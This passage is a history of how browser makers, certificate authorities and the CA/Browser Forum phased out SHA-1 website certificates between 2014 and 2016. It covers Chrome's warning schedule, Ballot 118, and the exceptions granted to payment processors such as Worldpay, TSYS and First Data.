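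In the CA/Browser Forum minutes, Andrews, who represented a large certificate authority, said that Microsoft could push back its SHA-1 deadline when it reviewed the policy. Tom Albertson of Microsoft told him that the date would most likely stay, because Microsoft already knew SHA-1 was fragile and did not see enough harm to customers to justify a delay. "It is possible, so that's why", Andrews replied. Past experience supported him. Another participant, Chris Bailey, described a familiar "double sunset", in which authorities announced a deadline, customers complained, and the authorities then arranged a grace period.

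The review also delayed the Forum's own rule. During the February meeting, Wilson circulated a rough draft that would have banned new SHA-1 certificates from 2016. A week later, in the exchange attached to *SHA1 Deprecation Ballot* (Wilson, 2014), he had doubts because, if the review found that some "Application X" needed more time, the Forum would have less than six months to agree on an exception. Sleevi saw no reason to delay everything for a hypothetical application, since root programs could grant exceptions themselves. But Hall recalled that members saw little sense in setting a date that Microsoft might change, and the Forum did not adopt dates for SHA-1 until October 2014, in Ballot 118 (CA/Browser Forum, 2014).

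In August 2014 Sleevi concluded that authorities were not taking Microsoft's plan seriously because Microsoft had left itself so much room to change it, but some were. Trend Micro had already changed its systems so that no customer could get a SHA-1 certificate lasting beyond 2016. GlobalSign was telling customers that Microsoft might bring its dates forward, and it made SHA-256 website certificates available on 31 March 2014, according to its *Transitioning to SHA-256*. But that release came nine years after NIST's advice, and Symantec still wanted to sell SHA-1 certificates that would be valid past the deadline.

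Sleevi had told the certificate authorities in February that if the Forum could not settle the matter, browser makers would take the message to site owners and users themselves. In August he proposed that Chrome begin to do so.

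## How did warnings and deadlines make the web move?

On 19 August 2014, Sleevi proposed that Chrome mark a site as insecure if its SHA-1 certificate ran past the end of 2015. Microsoft's deadline, after which Windows would refuse all SHA-1 certificates, was still more than two years away. Google wanted site owners to learn of the deadline while they had time to switch, and it doubted that emails from certificate authorities would reach them.

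### From the August proposal to the September schedule

Under the proposal, if a certificate was valid after 1 January 2016, Chrome would show a red padlock with a line through it. If it was valid after 1 January 2017, Chrome would also treat the site's files as "mixed content", its term for insecure material on a secure page. Images would still load, but scripts would not run until the visitor allowed them. Visitors would not have to click through a full-page warning in either case.

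Two days later Sleevi explained the plan to the certificate authorities on a conference call. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2014-08-21 Minutes* (2014), he expected the change to reach ordinary users in Chrome 39, about 12 weeks later. Kirk Hall of Trend Micro asked whether every site with a SHA-1 certificate expiring after 1 January 2016 would get a red slash through its padlock, and Sleevi said yes. Hall later wrote that the authorities had reacted to the deadlines with "stunned silence".

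In February, Google had first planned a harsher measure, under which Chrome would reject any SHA-1 certificate valid past the start of 2017, but it backed down after certificate authorities objected. Since then the move to SHA-2 had slowed. Kelvin Yiu of Microsoft reported on the August call that SHA-2's share of certificates had risen from 5% in December to about 23% in April, but only to about 27% by July.

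On 5 September the Chromium Blog published the final schedule, which spread the warnings over three versions of Chrome:

| SHA-1 certificate expires | Chrome 39 (November 2014) | Chrome 40 (after the holiday season) | Chrome 41 (early 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2015 | Normal padlock | Normal padlock | Normal padlock |
| 1 January to 31 May 2016 | Normal padlock | Normal padlock | Padlock with yellow triangle |
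| 1 June to 31 December 2016 | Normal padlock | Padlock with yellow triangle | Padlock with yellow triangle |
| 1 January 2017 or later | Padlock with yellow triangle | Blank page icon, as on an unencrypted site | Padlock with red X, "https" struck through |

This was much milder than the August plan. Sites whose certificates expired in 2016 would get at most a yellow triangle, and only after the Christmas shopping season. Sites with certificates running into 2017 would also start with the triangle. Two versions later, their warning would turn red and Chrome would start treating their files as mixed content. Chris Bentzel had suggested on the Chromium mailing list that Google delay the mixed-content treatment for a version or two, because blocking scripts could break some sites immediately.

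Entrust (2014) still complained that Google was giving two to six months' notice, whereas Microsoft had given three years. It later noted Chrome 40's release on 23 January 2015 and expected Chrome 41 around 6 March.

With those dates, the warnings for a SHA-1 certificate depend on when it expires. A certificate that expires on 31 December 2015 never gets a warning. One that expires on 31 March 2016 has a normal padlock until Chrome 41 adds a yellow triangle in March 2015. One that expires on 30 June 2016 gets the triangle in January 2015, with Chrome 40. One that expires on 30 June 2017 gets the triangle in November 2014, loses its padlock in January 2015 and has a red X by March, almost 22 months before Windows was due to stop accepting it.

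### Why Google used the expiry date

Google tied the warnings to expiry dates to change which certificates people bought. An existing certificate's expiry date made no difference to an attacker, because forging a certificate required a new signature.

Suppose a site owner was choosing between a one-year and a three-year SHA-1 certificate in October 2014. Under Microsoft's policy alone, the three-year certificate was the better buy, since it would work normally until January 2017. Under Chrome's schedule, it would get a yellow triangle within weeks and a red X within about five months, while the one-year certificate would never get a warning. Customers with long certificates would therefore complain to their certificate authority in early 2015, while it still had time to act. Authorities also had less to fear from competitors that kept selling SHA-1, because no SHA-1 certificate they sold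 would look normal in Chrome for more than about 15 months.

Site owners who needed SHA-1 for visitors with old computers could still avoid the warnings. They could ask their certificate authority to replace a long certificate with one that expired by the end of 2015, which Sleevi said was generally free. This gave them more than a year to prepare, but Brian Smith noted on the mailing list that it also let some wait until late 2015 to switch.

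Chrome read the expiry date of the site's own certificate and then checked every signature in the chain except the root's. Site owners who had already bought a SHA-256 certificate could therefore still get a warning they could not fix themselves if a higher authority had used SHA-1 to sign the subordinate authority's certificate.

The rule also penalised some owners who had bought their certificates in good faith. *SHA-1 Certificate Deprecation* (2014) noted that a five-year certificate bought after 1 January 2012 would turn red in the first half of 2015. Someone who bought one in January 2012 was buying 22 months before Microsoft announced any date.

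Google's sites still used SHA-1, but Google replaced their certificates about every three months, so they never triggered the warning. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign called this self-serving. The rule was the same for everyone, and short-lived certificates would leave much less to clean up in 2017, but few companies had Google's automated system for replacing certificates. Google's practice also made the warnings less convincing. One commenter on Google's Security Blog said that SHA-1 must still be safe if Google used it, and that the warnings would train people to ignore warnings.

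### Would a stop date have been enough?

Bruce Morton of Entrust saw no value in the warnings, because he expected the danger of collisions to end when certificate authorities stopped signing with SHA-1 in January 2016.

Beattie wanted Chrome to start on 1 January 2016 by marking only SHA-1 certificates issued from that date. In June 2016, it would add warnings based on expiry dates.

Sleevi replied to both that a browser cannot trust a certificate's start date. Yiu made a similar point on a Forum call on 4 September, saying that once somebody announced a successful attack, it would be hard to tell which certificates came from before it. WoSign, a Chinese authority, later proved them right by backdating SHA-1 certificates to get round the 2016 ban. Expiry dates are much harder to abuse, because an authority that writes an earlier one to avoid a warning also makes the certificate stop working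 earlier.

Chrome's warnings would not have stopped a forger, though, because he could give his rogue certificate a 2015 expiry date and visitors would see a normal padlock. Only a browser that refused SHA-1 altogether would protect them, and the warnings were meant to get websites ready for that refusal. Morton's argument was about whether old certificates were dangerous, and site owners would not have learned from even a complete answer to it that their certificates would fail in 2017.

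Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert had a better objection. He accepted the warnings for certificates that ran into 2017, but asked why Chrome should warn about those that would expire before the cut-off. Sleevi answered that their owners could not get another SHA-1 certificate after 1 January 2016. They might need one suddenly, as many sites had in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a bug that could expose a server's private key. The risk was real but small compared with certain failure in January 2017, and the yellow triangle was a fairer warning than the red mark Google had first proposed.

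### Was the red mark too severe?

Ben Wilson of DigiCert wrote that if he saw the red slash, he would think something more serious was wrong with the site's certificate or encryption. He compared browser symbols to traffic lights and wanted to keep red for the worst threats. Rick Andrews of Symantec added that unencrypted sites showed no warning, so people might think those sites were safer than ones with SHA-1 certificates.

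Sleevi replied that Chrome already used the red symbol for sites that tried to be secure and failed. He thought the only question was whether SHA-1 was secure enough to be marked as secure, and nobody working on Chrome thought it was. Adrienne Porter Felt, also on the Chrome team, replied to Andrews that an unencrypted connection "makes no promises, which at least isn't a false promise".

The red X that Chrome 41 would show for sites with long-lived SHA-1 certificates exaggerated the danger in early 2015. Forging a SHA-1 certificate by the best public method would still have cost billions of dollars. Unencrypted pages would get only a neutral symbol, although anyone on the same open wireless network could read them.

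Google also may not have needed a red warning. Steven Medin, who worked on certificates at Verizon, wrote that his customers wanted no flaws in what they bought, and that any mark short of perfect "may as well be an untrusted mark". If he was right, the yellow triangle would have been enough to make most of them act. Opera supported Google and planned to use the same thresholds, but it chose the milder approach of only removing the security badge, as it did for most other certificate problems.

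### How much notice did people get?

In an email exchange headed *Agenda for Beijing F2F 16-18 September 2014* (2014), Dean Coclin of Symantec called Google's announcement "sudden" and expected a huge impact on customers "with very little notice". Sleevi replied, in what he called a small correction, that "sudden" should be "recent" and "very little notice" should be "six months notice".

Sleevi was counting from the Forum's February meeting. Hall asked him to show where the new policy appeared in the minutes, and promised a "full and abject public apology" if he could. Sleevi quoted several passages, including one in which he had told the authorities that "we'll have to start taking away your security benefits soon" and another in which somebody mentioned that Chrome would count down the days until a site stopped working. The authorities had good reason to expect some action from Chrome,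 but they could not have worked out the schedule from the minutes, because none of the passages included the 2014 start date for warnings or the plan to apply them to certificates expiring in 2016.

Site owners had even less warning, because most of them had never heard of the Forum. A company that managed servers for other businesses commented on Google's Security Blog that it had over 40 servers and would need more than an hour for each. A customer of InCommon, a certificate service, had about 50 recent certificates and expected to replace them twice, first with shorter-lived SHA-1 certificates and then with SHA-2 ones once InCommon supplied them. Another InCommon customer had heard that SHA-2 would be available on 22 September, 17 days after Google's announcement. These customers could not have switched earlier even if they had known about the plan.

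Medin was worried about large companies. Retailers typically stop changing their web servers from late October to mid-February, he wrote, and during that time a senior vice president has to approve even one new certificate. He also described a bank with 35,000 certificates, which its staff normally replaced over a year. Replacing them in two months would mean six times the usual workload. That calculation assumes the bank would have to replace every certificate, when only SHA-1 certificates running past 2015 were affected. The holiday freeze was still a serious problem for the August plan.

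Nick Sullivan of Cloudflare likewise wrote that replacing every customer's certificate within weeks was "not a trivial task". Sleevi found this disconcerting, because Heartbleed had already forced companies to replace certificates on a large scale that year. If cryptographers found a better attack on SHA-1, companies would have to do it again, with less time. This was a good argument for being able to replace certificates quickly, but it didn't make it necessary to do so just before Christmas.

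Hall asked Google to wait six months, until about 1 March 2015, and he got much of what he wanted, since only the milder warnings came sooner. The red marks and the first warnings for certificates expiring in early 2016 were due in Chrome 41, which Entrust expected five days after Hall's date.

### Did the web need a gradual change?

Sleevi's main reason for starting early was to avoid a "flag day", a single date on which everybody has to change. He was also thinking of the security products that had stopped working when Chrome dropped MD5. He estimated that their makers would need about six months to release an update, and customers about another 12 months to install it.

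As a counterexample, Andrews cited the industry's agreement to stop using 1,024-bit keys in website certificates on a fixed date in 2013, without browser warnings, which he called "a non-event" for users. Sleevi answered that Mozilla had told certificate authorities to move away from these keys in October 2010, that many had kept issuing certificates that used them, and that Symantec had missed the final date. Andrews's example shows that a fixed date can work without warnings if everyone believes it will hold. But authorities had good reason to doubt Microsoft's SHA-1 date, because Microsoft was due to review it in July 2015.

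By Sleevi's own estimate, people needed 18 months' notice of the January 2017 cut-off, so they had to know about it by July 2015. Warnings in the spring of 2015 would have met that deadline and avoided the holiday season. But authorities could have used the extra months to sell more three-year SHA-1 certificates, which customers would have had to replace before 2017. Given both concerns, Google's compromise was reasonable, because the warnings that began in November 2014 were mild and applied only to certificates running into 2017.

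The authorities responded quickly. Entrust's representative had seen no value in the warnings, but within days of the September announcement the company advised customers whose users ran Chrome or Windows to replace any SHA-1 certificate that expired after 2015. At a Forum meeting in Beijing later that month, the Taiwanese authority TWCA asked whether the decision on warnings was final, because it needed to know before it could plan its move to SHA-2.

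### Mozilla's quieter plan

Mozilla announced its plan in late September in *Phasing Out Certificates with SHA-1 based Signature Algorithms*. It agreed with Microsoft and Google that certificate authorities should stop issuing SHA-1 certificates by January 2016 and that browsers should stop trusting them in January 2017. But until 2016, Firefox would show warnings only in the Web Console, a developer tool that ordinary visitors rarely open. The warning would be more prominent for certificates valid past the start of 2017.

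From 1 January 2016, Firefox would show an "Untrusted Connection" error for newly issued SHA-1 certificates, and a year later for all SHA-1 certificates. When a reader asked whether users would see anything before 2016, Gervase Markham of Mozilla replied that nothing was planned at the moment.

This approach spared visitors from warnings they could do nothing about. But it would mainly reach developers who were already looking for problems, while Google was worried about owners who ignored even emails from their certificate authority. The 2016 step also had the weakness Sleevi had pointed out in Beattie's proposal, because Firefox would have to rely on a certificate's start date to decide whether it was new.

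Microsoft had not yet decided what to show visitors. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 33 Meeting in Beijing, China, 16-18 September 2014* (2014), Tom Albertson of Microsoft had suggested warnings four months earlier, and Google had since announced its plan. By late September the three companies agreed on the final dates, but only Google had a schedule for warning visitors before 2016.

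### Ballot 118

The Forum acted after the browser makers. The CA/Browser Forum's *2014-09-04 Minutes* (2014) record a call held the day before Google published its final schedule. Wilson told the members he had set aside his draft ballot on SHA-1 because they couldn't make progress. Eddy Nigg of StartCom, another certificate authority, questioned whether Google had followed due process and asked browser makers to bring such changes to the Forum. Hall suggested browser makers put their proposals to a vote first, and "go do what you have to" if the Forum did not respond.

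Sleevi replied that browser makers had already tried this in February and met vocal opposition. He added that the Baseline Requirements were only the lower end of what browser makers would demand. Hall's procedure was sensible in principle, but the Forum had known about Microsoft's dates for ten months and still had no rule.

The members revived the draft in Beijing two weeks later. Some were still unhappy, and Wayne Thayer of Go Daddy said more debate in the Forum would have been valuable. Wilson told them Google had thought going through the Forum would be futile. Yiu formally proposed the ballot on 2 October. Sleevi endorsed it, as did Hall, who had been one of the strongest critics of Google's timetable.

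The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 118* (2014) gave a single reason for the change, which was that several software makers had announced that they were phasing out SHA-1. It replaced the old footnote about "a substantial portion" of users with dated rules:

- From 1 January 2016, authorities "MUST NOT" issue new SHA-1 certificates to websites or subordinate authorities.
- From 16 January 2015, they "SHOULD NOT" issue SHA-1 website certificates that expire after 1 January 2017, and anyone who used such a certificate did so at their own risk.
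- SHA-2 website certificates "SHOULD NOT" depend on a subordinate authority's SHA-1 certificate.

Besides roots, the ballot exempted cross-certificates, which link one authority's chain to another's. Authorities could also use SHA-1 for another year in certificates that helped browsers check whether a website's certificate had been revoked.

Voting closed on 16 October. Twenty-three authorities and four browser makers (Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Opera) voted in favour, and only SECOM Trust Systems, a Japanese authority, voted against. In February the Forum had been unable to agree even to copy Microsoft's dates into its rules. Since then Google had shown that it would act without the Forum, so an authority could no longer preserve the market for long-lived SHA-1 certificates by voting no.

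### From "MUST NOT" to "SHOULD NOT"

In the Forum's rules, "MUST NOT" is a prohibition and "SHOULD NOT" is a recommendation. A week after Yiu proposed the ballot, Beattie (2014), in *Ballot 118*, asked whether Yiu meant "SHOULD NOT" for certificates valid into 2017. Beattie pointed out that this wording would let authorities keep issuing them, although he had left Beijing with the impression that the new rules would be compulsory.

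In *Ballot 118*, Yiu (2014) thanked him for catching this and said that Microsoft wanted "MUST NOT" both there and in the rule on subordinate certificates. Yiu recalled Albertson telling him that Wilson had changed the wording "administratively" because some authorities might need more time to stop selling certificates that ran into 2017. Yiu added that this reason did not apply to the rule on subordinate certificates. The Forum nevertheless passed the ballot with "SHOULD NOT" in both places.

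This left a large gap, in which an authority could follow the Forum's rules throughout 2015 and still sell a SHA-1 certificate that would fail before it expired. The ballot had effectively adopted the position Andrews took for Symantec in February, which was to keep selling such certificates and warn the buyers. Chrome's schedule covered much of the gap, because by the spring of 2015 the browser would show a red X for any such certificate from the day its owner installed it. Without those warnings, the recommendation would have had little force until Windows began refusing SHA-1.

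### What the vote added

For most authorities, the compulsory part of Ballot 118 changed very little. Microsoft's root program already required them to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates in January 2016, and few could risk losing their place in Windows. When members were discussing in Beijing whether the stop date should be compulsory, Albertson had told them it would not matter if the Forum wrote "SHOULD NOT", because Microsoft's own policy was "MUST NOT".

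The vote did make the date harder to move. Microsoft could have relaxed its own policy at the 2015 review, but changing the Baseline Requirements would take another ballot. Authorities could also show reluctant customers a rule that the whole industry had accepted. Auditors would eventually be able to check compliance, although Beattie had warned in Beijing that the rule could take a year or two to become part of the audits.

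A ban on new SHA-1 certificates also helped people whose old software would never refuse SHA-1, which browser warnings could not do. Markham (2014), in *Ballot 118*, explained that if each site could use only one certificate, a Forum ban would have much the same effect as a ban by browsers, since every site has to work in modern browsers. But if servers sent SHA-1 certificates only to old browsers, as Brian Smith had suggested in February, users of modern browsers would never see a warning. Authorities would still be signing with SHA-1, and each signature would give a forger another opportunity.

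The same people would bear much of the burden. Markham was thinking of Mozilla's download site, where people with old versions of Windows XP went to get a secure browser. If the site used only SHA-256, he wrote, they would already need a browser that supported SHA-256 to download one. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla later reported that switching the site to SHA-2 had reduced Firefox downloads by 145,000 a week, and that Mozilla had switched back for the time being. Mozilla still voted for the ballot. From January 2016, anyone who still needed a new SHA-1 certificate for old devices would have to ask for an exception.

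## Who asked for more time, and what did they get?

Under the Forum's rules, certificate authorities had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates at the end of 2015, and browsers would stop accepting them a year later. A company running late could buy a certificate in December 2015 and use it throughout 2016 without asking for an exception. The companies that asked for one wanted new SHA-1 certificates after the ban had begun, and Symantec took most of their requests to the browser makers.

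### Ballot 152

On 2 October 2015, Rick Andrews of Symantec proposed letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates to websites for another year, as long as the certificates expired by the end of 2016. The proposal, Ballot 152, had the support of Entrust, Trend Micro and, more surprisingly, Microsoft, whose own deadline it would have relaxed. Andrews wrote that nearly all customers could switch in time, but that a few very large ones could not. They had thousands of certificates to replace and froze changes to their systems at the end of the year.

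He added that these customers accepted the risk, but they weren't the only ones exposed to it, because a forgery could harm visitors to any website. The proposed rule would have let any authority sell a SHA-1 certificate to anyone, not just to the large customers. Its one new safeguard would have required authorities to sign these certificates with subordinate certificates that could not vouch for further authorities. A forger could still have made a false website certificate, but not a rogue authority like the one of 2008.

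On 8 October, news of the freestart collision reached the Forum's mailing list. Rob Stradling of Comodo forwarded the discoverers' advice to reject Ballot 152 and asked whether the ballot was dead yet. Abalea (2015), in *The Shappening*, replied that the industry had taken too long to get rid of MD5 and should do better with SHA-1. On 12 October, Andrews withdrew the ballot in a single sentence that gave no reason.

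The collision probably ended the ballot, but the ballot already had opponents. Eric Mill, writing from outside the Forum, argued that large companies could make their case through their certificate authorities, while the public had no one to speak for it. He wrote that if those companies lost confidence in the Forum, the worst likely result was that they would stop using public certificates for equipment that had never needed them, which he thought would be an improvement.

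Later that month, after the attempt to get more time, Mozilla announced it was considering refusing all SHA-1 certificates from July 2016, six months earlier than planned.

### SHA-1 for old devices only

In December 2015, Cloudflare and Facebook asked for a permanent exception for people whose devices could not use SHA-2. Cloudflare's *SHA-1 Deprecation* (2015) reported that at least 98.31% of visitors' browsers supported SHA-2 in tests over several weeks. Cloudflare counted about 2.2 billion unique visitors a month, so the other 1.69% came to more than 37 million people. This figure is rough because someone with two devices can count as two visitors.

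The share without SHA-2 support was 6.08% in China, 5.39% in Cameroon and 5.25% in Yemen, but only 0.74% in the United States. The devices included old Windows computers and Android phones less than five years old. Their owners would see an error page instead of any site that used only SHA-2.

Cloudflare had built a two-certificate system like the one Brian Smith had suggested to the Forum in 2014. It sent SHA-1 certificates only to browsers that could not handle SHA-2. Facebook and the Chinese retailer Alibaba already did something similar. Cloudflare turned the system on for all its paying customers, who ran about 4,000 of the 100,000 most popular sites.

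These sites would need new SHA-1 certificates after 2015, so the two companies asked the Forum to create a "Legacy Verified" class of certificates. Authorities would issue them only to organisations that could show they sent SHA-1 certificates to old browsers and no others. An organisation would have to stop sending them if somebody found a way to trick modern browsers into accepting them and nobody could fix the flaw. Twitter backed the proposal two weeks later.

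Markham's 2014 objection to such systems still applied, because authorities would go on signing with SHA-1. However carefully Facebook chose which visitors got the original certificate, it could not stop a forger from using the copied signature on his own server. The vetting would have given some protection, though, because a forger would have struggled to order a certificate from an authority that sold only to companies like Facebook.

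The proposal also made more sense for 2017 than for 2016. During 2016, most modern browsers would still accept SHA-1, so a forged certificate would have endangered nearly everyone. Cloudflare and Facebook agreed that modern browsers should refuse SHA-1. Once those browsers did, a forgery could deceive only people with old browsers, who would otherwise have no access to encrypted sites.

The Forum did not create the new class. In *Phasing Out SHA-1 Certificates*, Mozilla told certificate authorities not to issue any SHA-1 certificates under the roots it trusted. Meanwhile, Cloudflare had advised site owners worried about old browsers to buy a SHA-1 certificate before the end of the year.

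### Worldpay's forgotten renewals

Worldpay, a large payment processor, forgot to do this for some of its servers. On 23 February 2016, Markham wrote on Mozilla's public mailing list that the company needed nine SHA-1 certificates within five days (*Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*, 2016). Without them, more than 10,000 payment terminals around the world would stop working. The terminals could not use SHA-256, and Worldpay could not replace them in time.

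The certificates were for the servers that the terminals connected to, and no browser would ever visit those servers. Browser makers had a say because many terminal makers had copied the browsers' root lists into their devices years earlier, often without telling the certificate authorities, so the terminals would only accept certificates from an authority that browsers also trusted. A forger who created a second certificate with the same SHA-1 hash as one of these could use it against people browsing the web.

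Symantec, Worldpay's certificate authority, wanted to know that browser makers would not punish it when its auditor reported the breach. After a day's discussion, Mozilla agreed on these conditions:

- Symantec could issue certificates only for seven named servers.
- It had to enter them in a public Certificate Transparency log and announce them on two public mailing lists.
- They had to expire within 90 days, and by 31 December 2016 at the latest. Worldpay could ask for replacements, with two weeks' notice.
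- Each serial number had to contain at least 80 random bits.
- Symantec's auditor had to confirm that it had issued no other SHA-1 certificates beyond those in the log.
- Anyone else who wanted an exception had to ask publicly at least two weeks ahead.

Symantec issued seven certificates two days later, and by 1 March Mozilla had added them to a list of certificates that Firefox rejects. Markham had first wanted Symantec's servers to report them as revoked too, at least to Firefox. But the terminals also checked for revocation and would have stopped working if told the certificates were revoked. Mozilla decided that giving different answers to different software was bad design.

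Andrew Ayer, a participant on the mailing list, opposed the exception. He argued that publishing and revoking the certificates would not help, because the danger came from a colliding certificate that nobody had published or revoked. Richard Barnes of Mozilla conceded this but thought the risk was acceptable, because Mozilla knew who was ordering the certificates. If Worldpay was honest, an outsider would need to find a second preimage, and Barnes knew of no progress on that problem. If Mozilla didn't trust Worldpay, it could demand more random bits in the serial numbers. Barnes also thought 90-day certificates would push Worldpay to upgrade, though he admitted they could lead to more SHA-1 signatures if the upgrade took too long.

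The 80 random bits were the best protection, because with them even a dishonest Worldpay employee could not have prepared a second certificate with the same hash. But Mozilla had to rely on Symantec to generate the bits properly, and another participant, Charles Reiss, had noticed that Symantec did not always include even the 20 bits that the Forum then recommended.

Barnes had no equally good answer to Ayer's other argument, about moral hazard (the tendency to take less care when somebody else will deal with the consequences). Ayer expected other companies to conclude they didn't need to take deadlines seriously. Markham replied that refusing the exception would mainly hurt the shops that used Worldpay's terminals. Ayer answered that Worldpay had revenue of £3.6 billion in 2014 and could send its merchants old-fashioned card imprinters by overnight courier. Brian Smith, who had by then left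 Mozilla, added that the exception punished competitors of Worldpay and Symantec that had spent money, or turned down business, to meet the deadline.

Kirk Hall of Trend Micro pointed out that if Worldpay had remembered its renewals in December, it could have bought certificates that lasted all of 2016, with none of Mozilla's conditions. Worldpay therefore got stricter terms than a customer who had renewed on time. That makes imitating Worldpay less attractive, though it doesn't remove the moral hazard.

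The decision applied only to Mozilla's root program. Mozilla warned that other browser makers might still treat the certificates as a violation, and Markham said a few days later that he did not know what those companies had told Symantec.

### Withdrawn roots

Most of Worldpay's terminals didn't need an exception. A certificate authority can ask browser makers to remove one of its old roots from their trusted lists. Up-to-date browsers then reject every certificate under that root, so browser makers have little reason to object if the authority keeps signing with SHA-1 under it. An old payment terminal whose copy of the list is never updated still trusts the root and keeps working.

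Withdrawing a root is better for users of modern browsers than granting an exception. An exception leaves the public exposed to forged certificates, but a certificate forged under a withdrawn root can deceive only devices that still trust that root. Many of those devices are the reason the authority still uses SHA-1. Withdrawal carries some risk too, because some software makers are slow to update their copies of the browsers' lists of trusted roots.

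The method also works only if the root is already on the device. Markham reported that more than 200,000 terminals used Worldpay's servers and that about 90% of them trusted a root Symantec had withdrawn. About 20,000 did not, twice the number he had first given. Dean Coclin of Symantec put the share that did not trust the root at 10% to 15%.

Stradling suggested several ways to reach the remaining terminals. One authority's withdrawn root could be used to sign another's, which those terminals might trust. Symantec could also issue certificates with a flaw, such as a 1,024-bit key, that modern browsers would reject but old terminals would accept. These were good ideas because they would have kept the risk away from browsers. But Worldpay would have had only four days to test them on many kinds of terminal, including some whose documentation had been lost.

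By October 2016, several authorities had evidently withdrawn roots for use with old devices. When someone on Mozilla's mailing list proposed doing this, Markham replied that it had effectively happened already, and that a company could still buy a SHA-1 certificate from the right authority.

### A formal procedure

Other payment processors had the same problem as Worldpay, and the Forum discussed it at a meeting in Bilbao in May. On 3 June, Whalley (2016) set out how Google thought a certificate authority should apply for an exception, in *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure*. He wanted a more structured process than the one used for Worldpay, and did not promise that browser makers would approve any application.

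An applicant had to explain who it was, what would break, what else it had tried and how it had missed the deadline. The authority then had to prepare the complete certificates, including their serial numbers, and publish them unsigned. It had to wait at least ten days before signing them, during which anyone could ask questions and test the certificates for signs of a collision attack. Each browser maker then gave its own answer, and after an early revision Whalley required them to copy it to the public list. The new certificates had to match existing ones and expire by the end of 2016.

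Symantec asked for some details to stay private. Coclin reported that members of a financial industry security group were worried about exposing payment systems, and suggested leaving the applicant's identity out of the public version. Sleevi asked whether the public would want to know if the applicant were the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. In the exchange that Coclin forwarded, Google refused to keep any of the procedure private, because secrecy would invite coercion and negligence. Another participant in *Proposal of a SHA-1 exception procedure* complained that one step amounted to "shaming" the applicant.

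Microsoft cared mainly about the collision test, according to another message in the discussion. Marc Stevens had written software to perform it. Known attacks on SHA-1 make two files differ in particular patterns, which control how the differences spread through the function's 80 steps. The software needs only one of the files, and checks whether a second file that differed from it in a given pattern would have the same fingerprint. If so, somebody almost certainly built the file for an attack.

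Lamb (2016), in *SHA-1 exception First Data*, explained how the other steps also made an attack harder. The authority assembled the certificate, so an applicant could not control every detail. Reviewers could look for unexplained random text and ask for a small change that would ruin any collision the applicant had computed. The slow process also prevented a forger from making hundreds of attempts. Publishing the serial number ten days early did not help an outsider, who would need a second preimage because the whole certificate was already fixed.

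### TSYS and the random text

TSYS, another American payment processor, was the first to use the procedure. Its SHA-1 certificates would expire on 3 August 2016, and about 60,000 terminals still depended on them, down from an estimated 300,000. *Application for SHA-1 Issuance* (Coclin, 2016) attributes part of the reduction to successful updates and part to the discovery that some devices on the original list had never needed an update. Somebody had to update each terminal by hand or replace it.

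Symantec had told TSYS about the move to SHA-2 in April 2014. In a reply that Coclin forwarded, TSYS admitted that the responsible team had received the notices but had not understood what they meant for terminals owned by many different businesses. Sleevi read TSYS's timeline to mean that the company began planning in January 2015 and discovered the remaining problem that November. TSYS could still have bought certificates lasting through 2016, as other companies were doing.

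The application began with a mistake on 12 July, when Symantec's staff signed eight certificates that they were supposed to prepare unsigned for publication. Modi (2016), in *Certificate Incident*, explained that Symantec had blocked its online systems from issuing SHA-1 website certificates, so several employees had done the work together on an offline system. Nobody had made it clear that they should stop before signing.

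Symantec revoked the certificates, and Ayer again objected that this would not revoke a forged twin. Nick Lamb replied that a forger would have needed to know the serial numbers in advance. Ayer countered that Symantec guaranteed only 20 random bits and had used predictable serial numbers even when Microsoft required 64 random bits. Modi said that outsiders could not have predicted the numbers on the offline system. Mozilla later judged the risk minimal, because Symantec had not released the certificates and had soon issued nearly identical ones. The mistake was still embarrassing, because the procedure depended on people examining the certificates before anyone signed them.

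Symantec submitted the application a few days later, about two weeks before TSYS needed the certificates. Coclin blamed the short notice on the negotiations over the procedure and the time TSYS had taken to approve its application. Markham had already complained that a short deadline made it look as if TSYS and Symantec wanted to "bounce" browser makers into agreeing.

Reviewers soon noticed that the TSYS department name in each certificate ended in random-looking characters, such as "bbL6gMDyTZU8". Lamb (2016), in *TSYS Application for SHA-1 Issuance*, noted that an earlier certificate had used only "TDS-NewYork". Random-looking text can hide collision data, so he wanted TSYS to explain the characters or apply again without them.

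TSYS first described the text as a "cryptographically created identity value". When Whalley asked for more detail, TSYS said it had generated the text with the password manager 1Password. Coclin relayed that support staff used the text to tell similar connections apart, and that the connections would work without it. This was probably true, but it meant TSYS had put suspicious text into a certificate only for convenience.

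The collision test was more reassuring. Stevens (2016) checked the first eight certificates and a later set of seven against 5,120 patterns of differences, including every published one, and found no sign of an attack. The test took about a seventh of a second for each set. It could still have missed an attack based on an entirely unknown kind of pattern.

*SHA-1 exception application status* (Whalley, 2016) records that Microsoft and Google approved the application on 29 July, the day the ten days ended. Mozilla had made its approval depend on Google's. TSYS could now use its certificates until February 2017, although the procedure required them to expire by the end of 2016. TSYS had asked for the extra weeks because the end of December is one of the busiest times for card payments. Even Ayer supported the later date. He argued that the danger arose when Symantec signed the certificates,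 so using them for a few more weeks would not increase it.

### First Data's 300,000 merchants

First Data, a much larger processor, applied on 29 September 2016 for new certificates that would last until 15 March 2017. Its existing certificates would expire on 27 October, and about 300,000 merchants, a quarter of the customers concerned, had not upgraded.

First Data had told its customers to be ready by June, then extended the deadline to August, and only afterwards checked how many were ready. Coclin (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*, relayed the company's explanation that many small merchants had bought their business with the terminal already installed, or no longer knew who maintained the terminal. First Data did not control most of the equipment, which included more than 1,200 kinds of device and software. It had considered using withdrawn root certificates, but newer terminals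 didn't have them, and adding one by hand would take about as much work as an upgrade.

Markham was less sympathetic than he had been to Worldpay. Many of the tills were ordinary Windows or Linux computers, which he thought should be easy to update. In the questions and answers Coclin posted, Markham also raised the moral hazard Ayer had warned about in February. Other processors had made a huge effort to meet the deadline, or had at least bought enough certificates to last until the end of the year, and each extension penalised them.

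First Data proposed "short burst" upgrades to get its customers' attention. It would switch its servers to SHA-256 for short periods at different times of day, so that old terminals would briefly stop working and their owners would ask why. This resembled Chrome's warnings and was a clever way to reach people who ignored letters, but First Data planned to begin on 18 October, nine days before its certificates expired.

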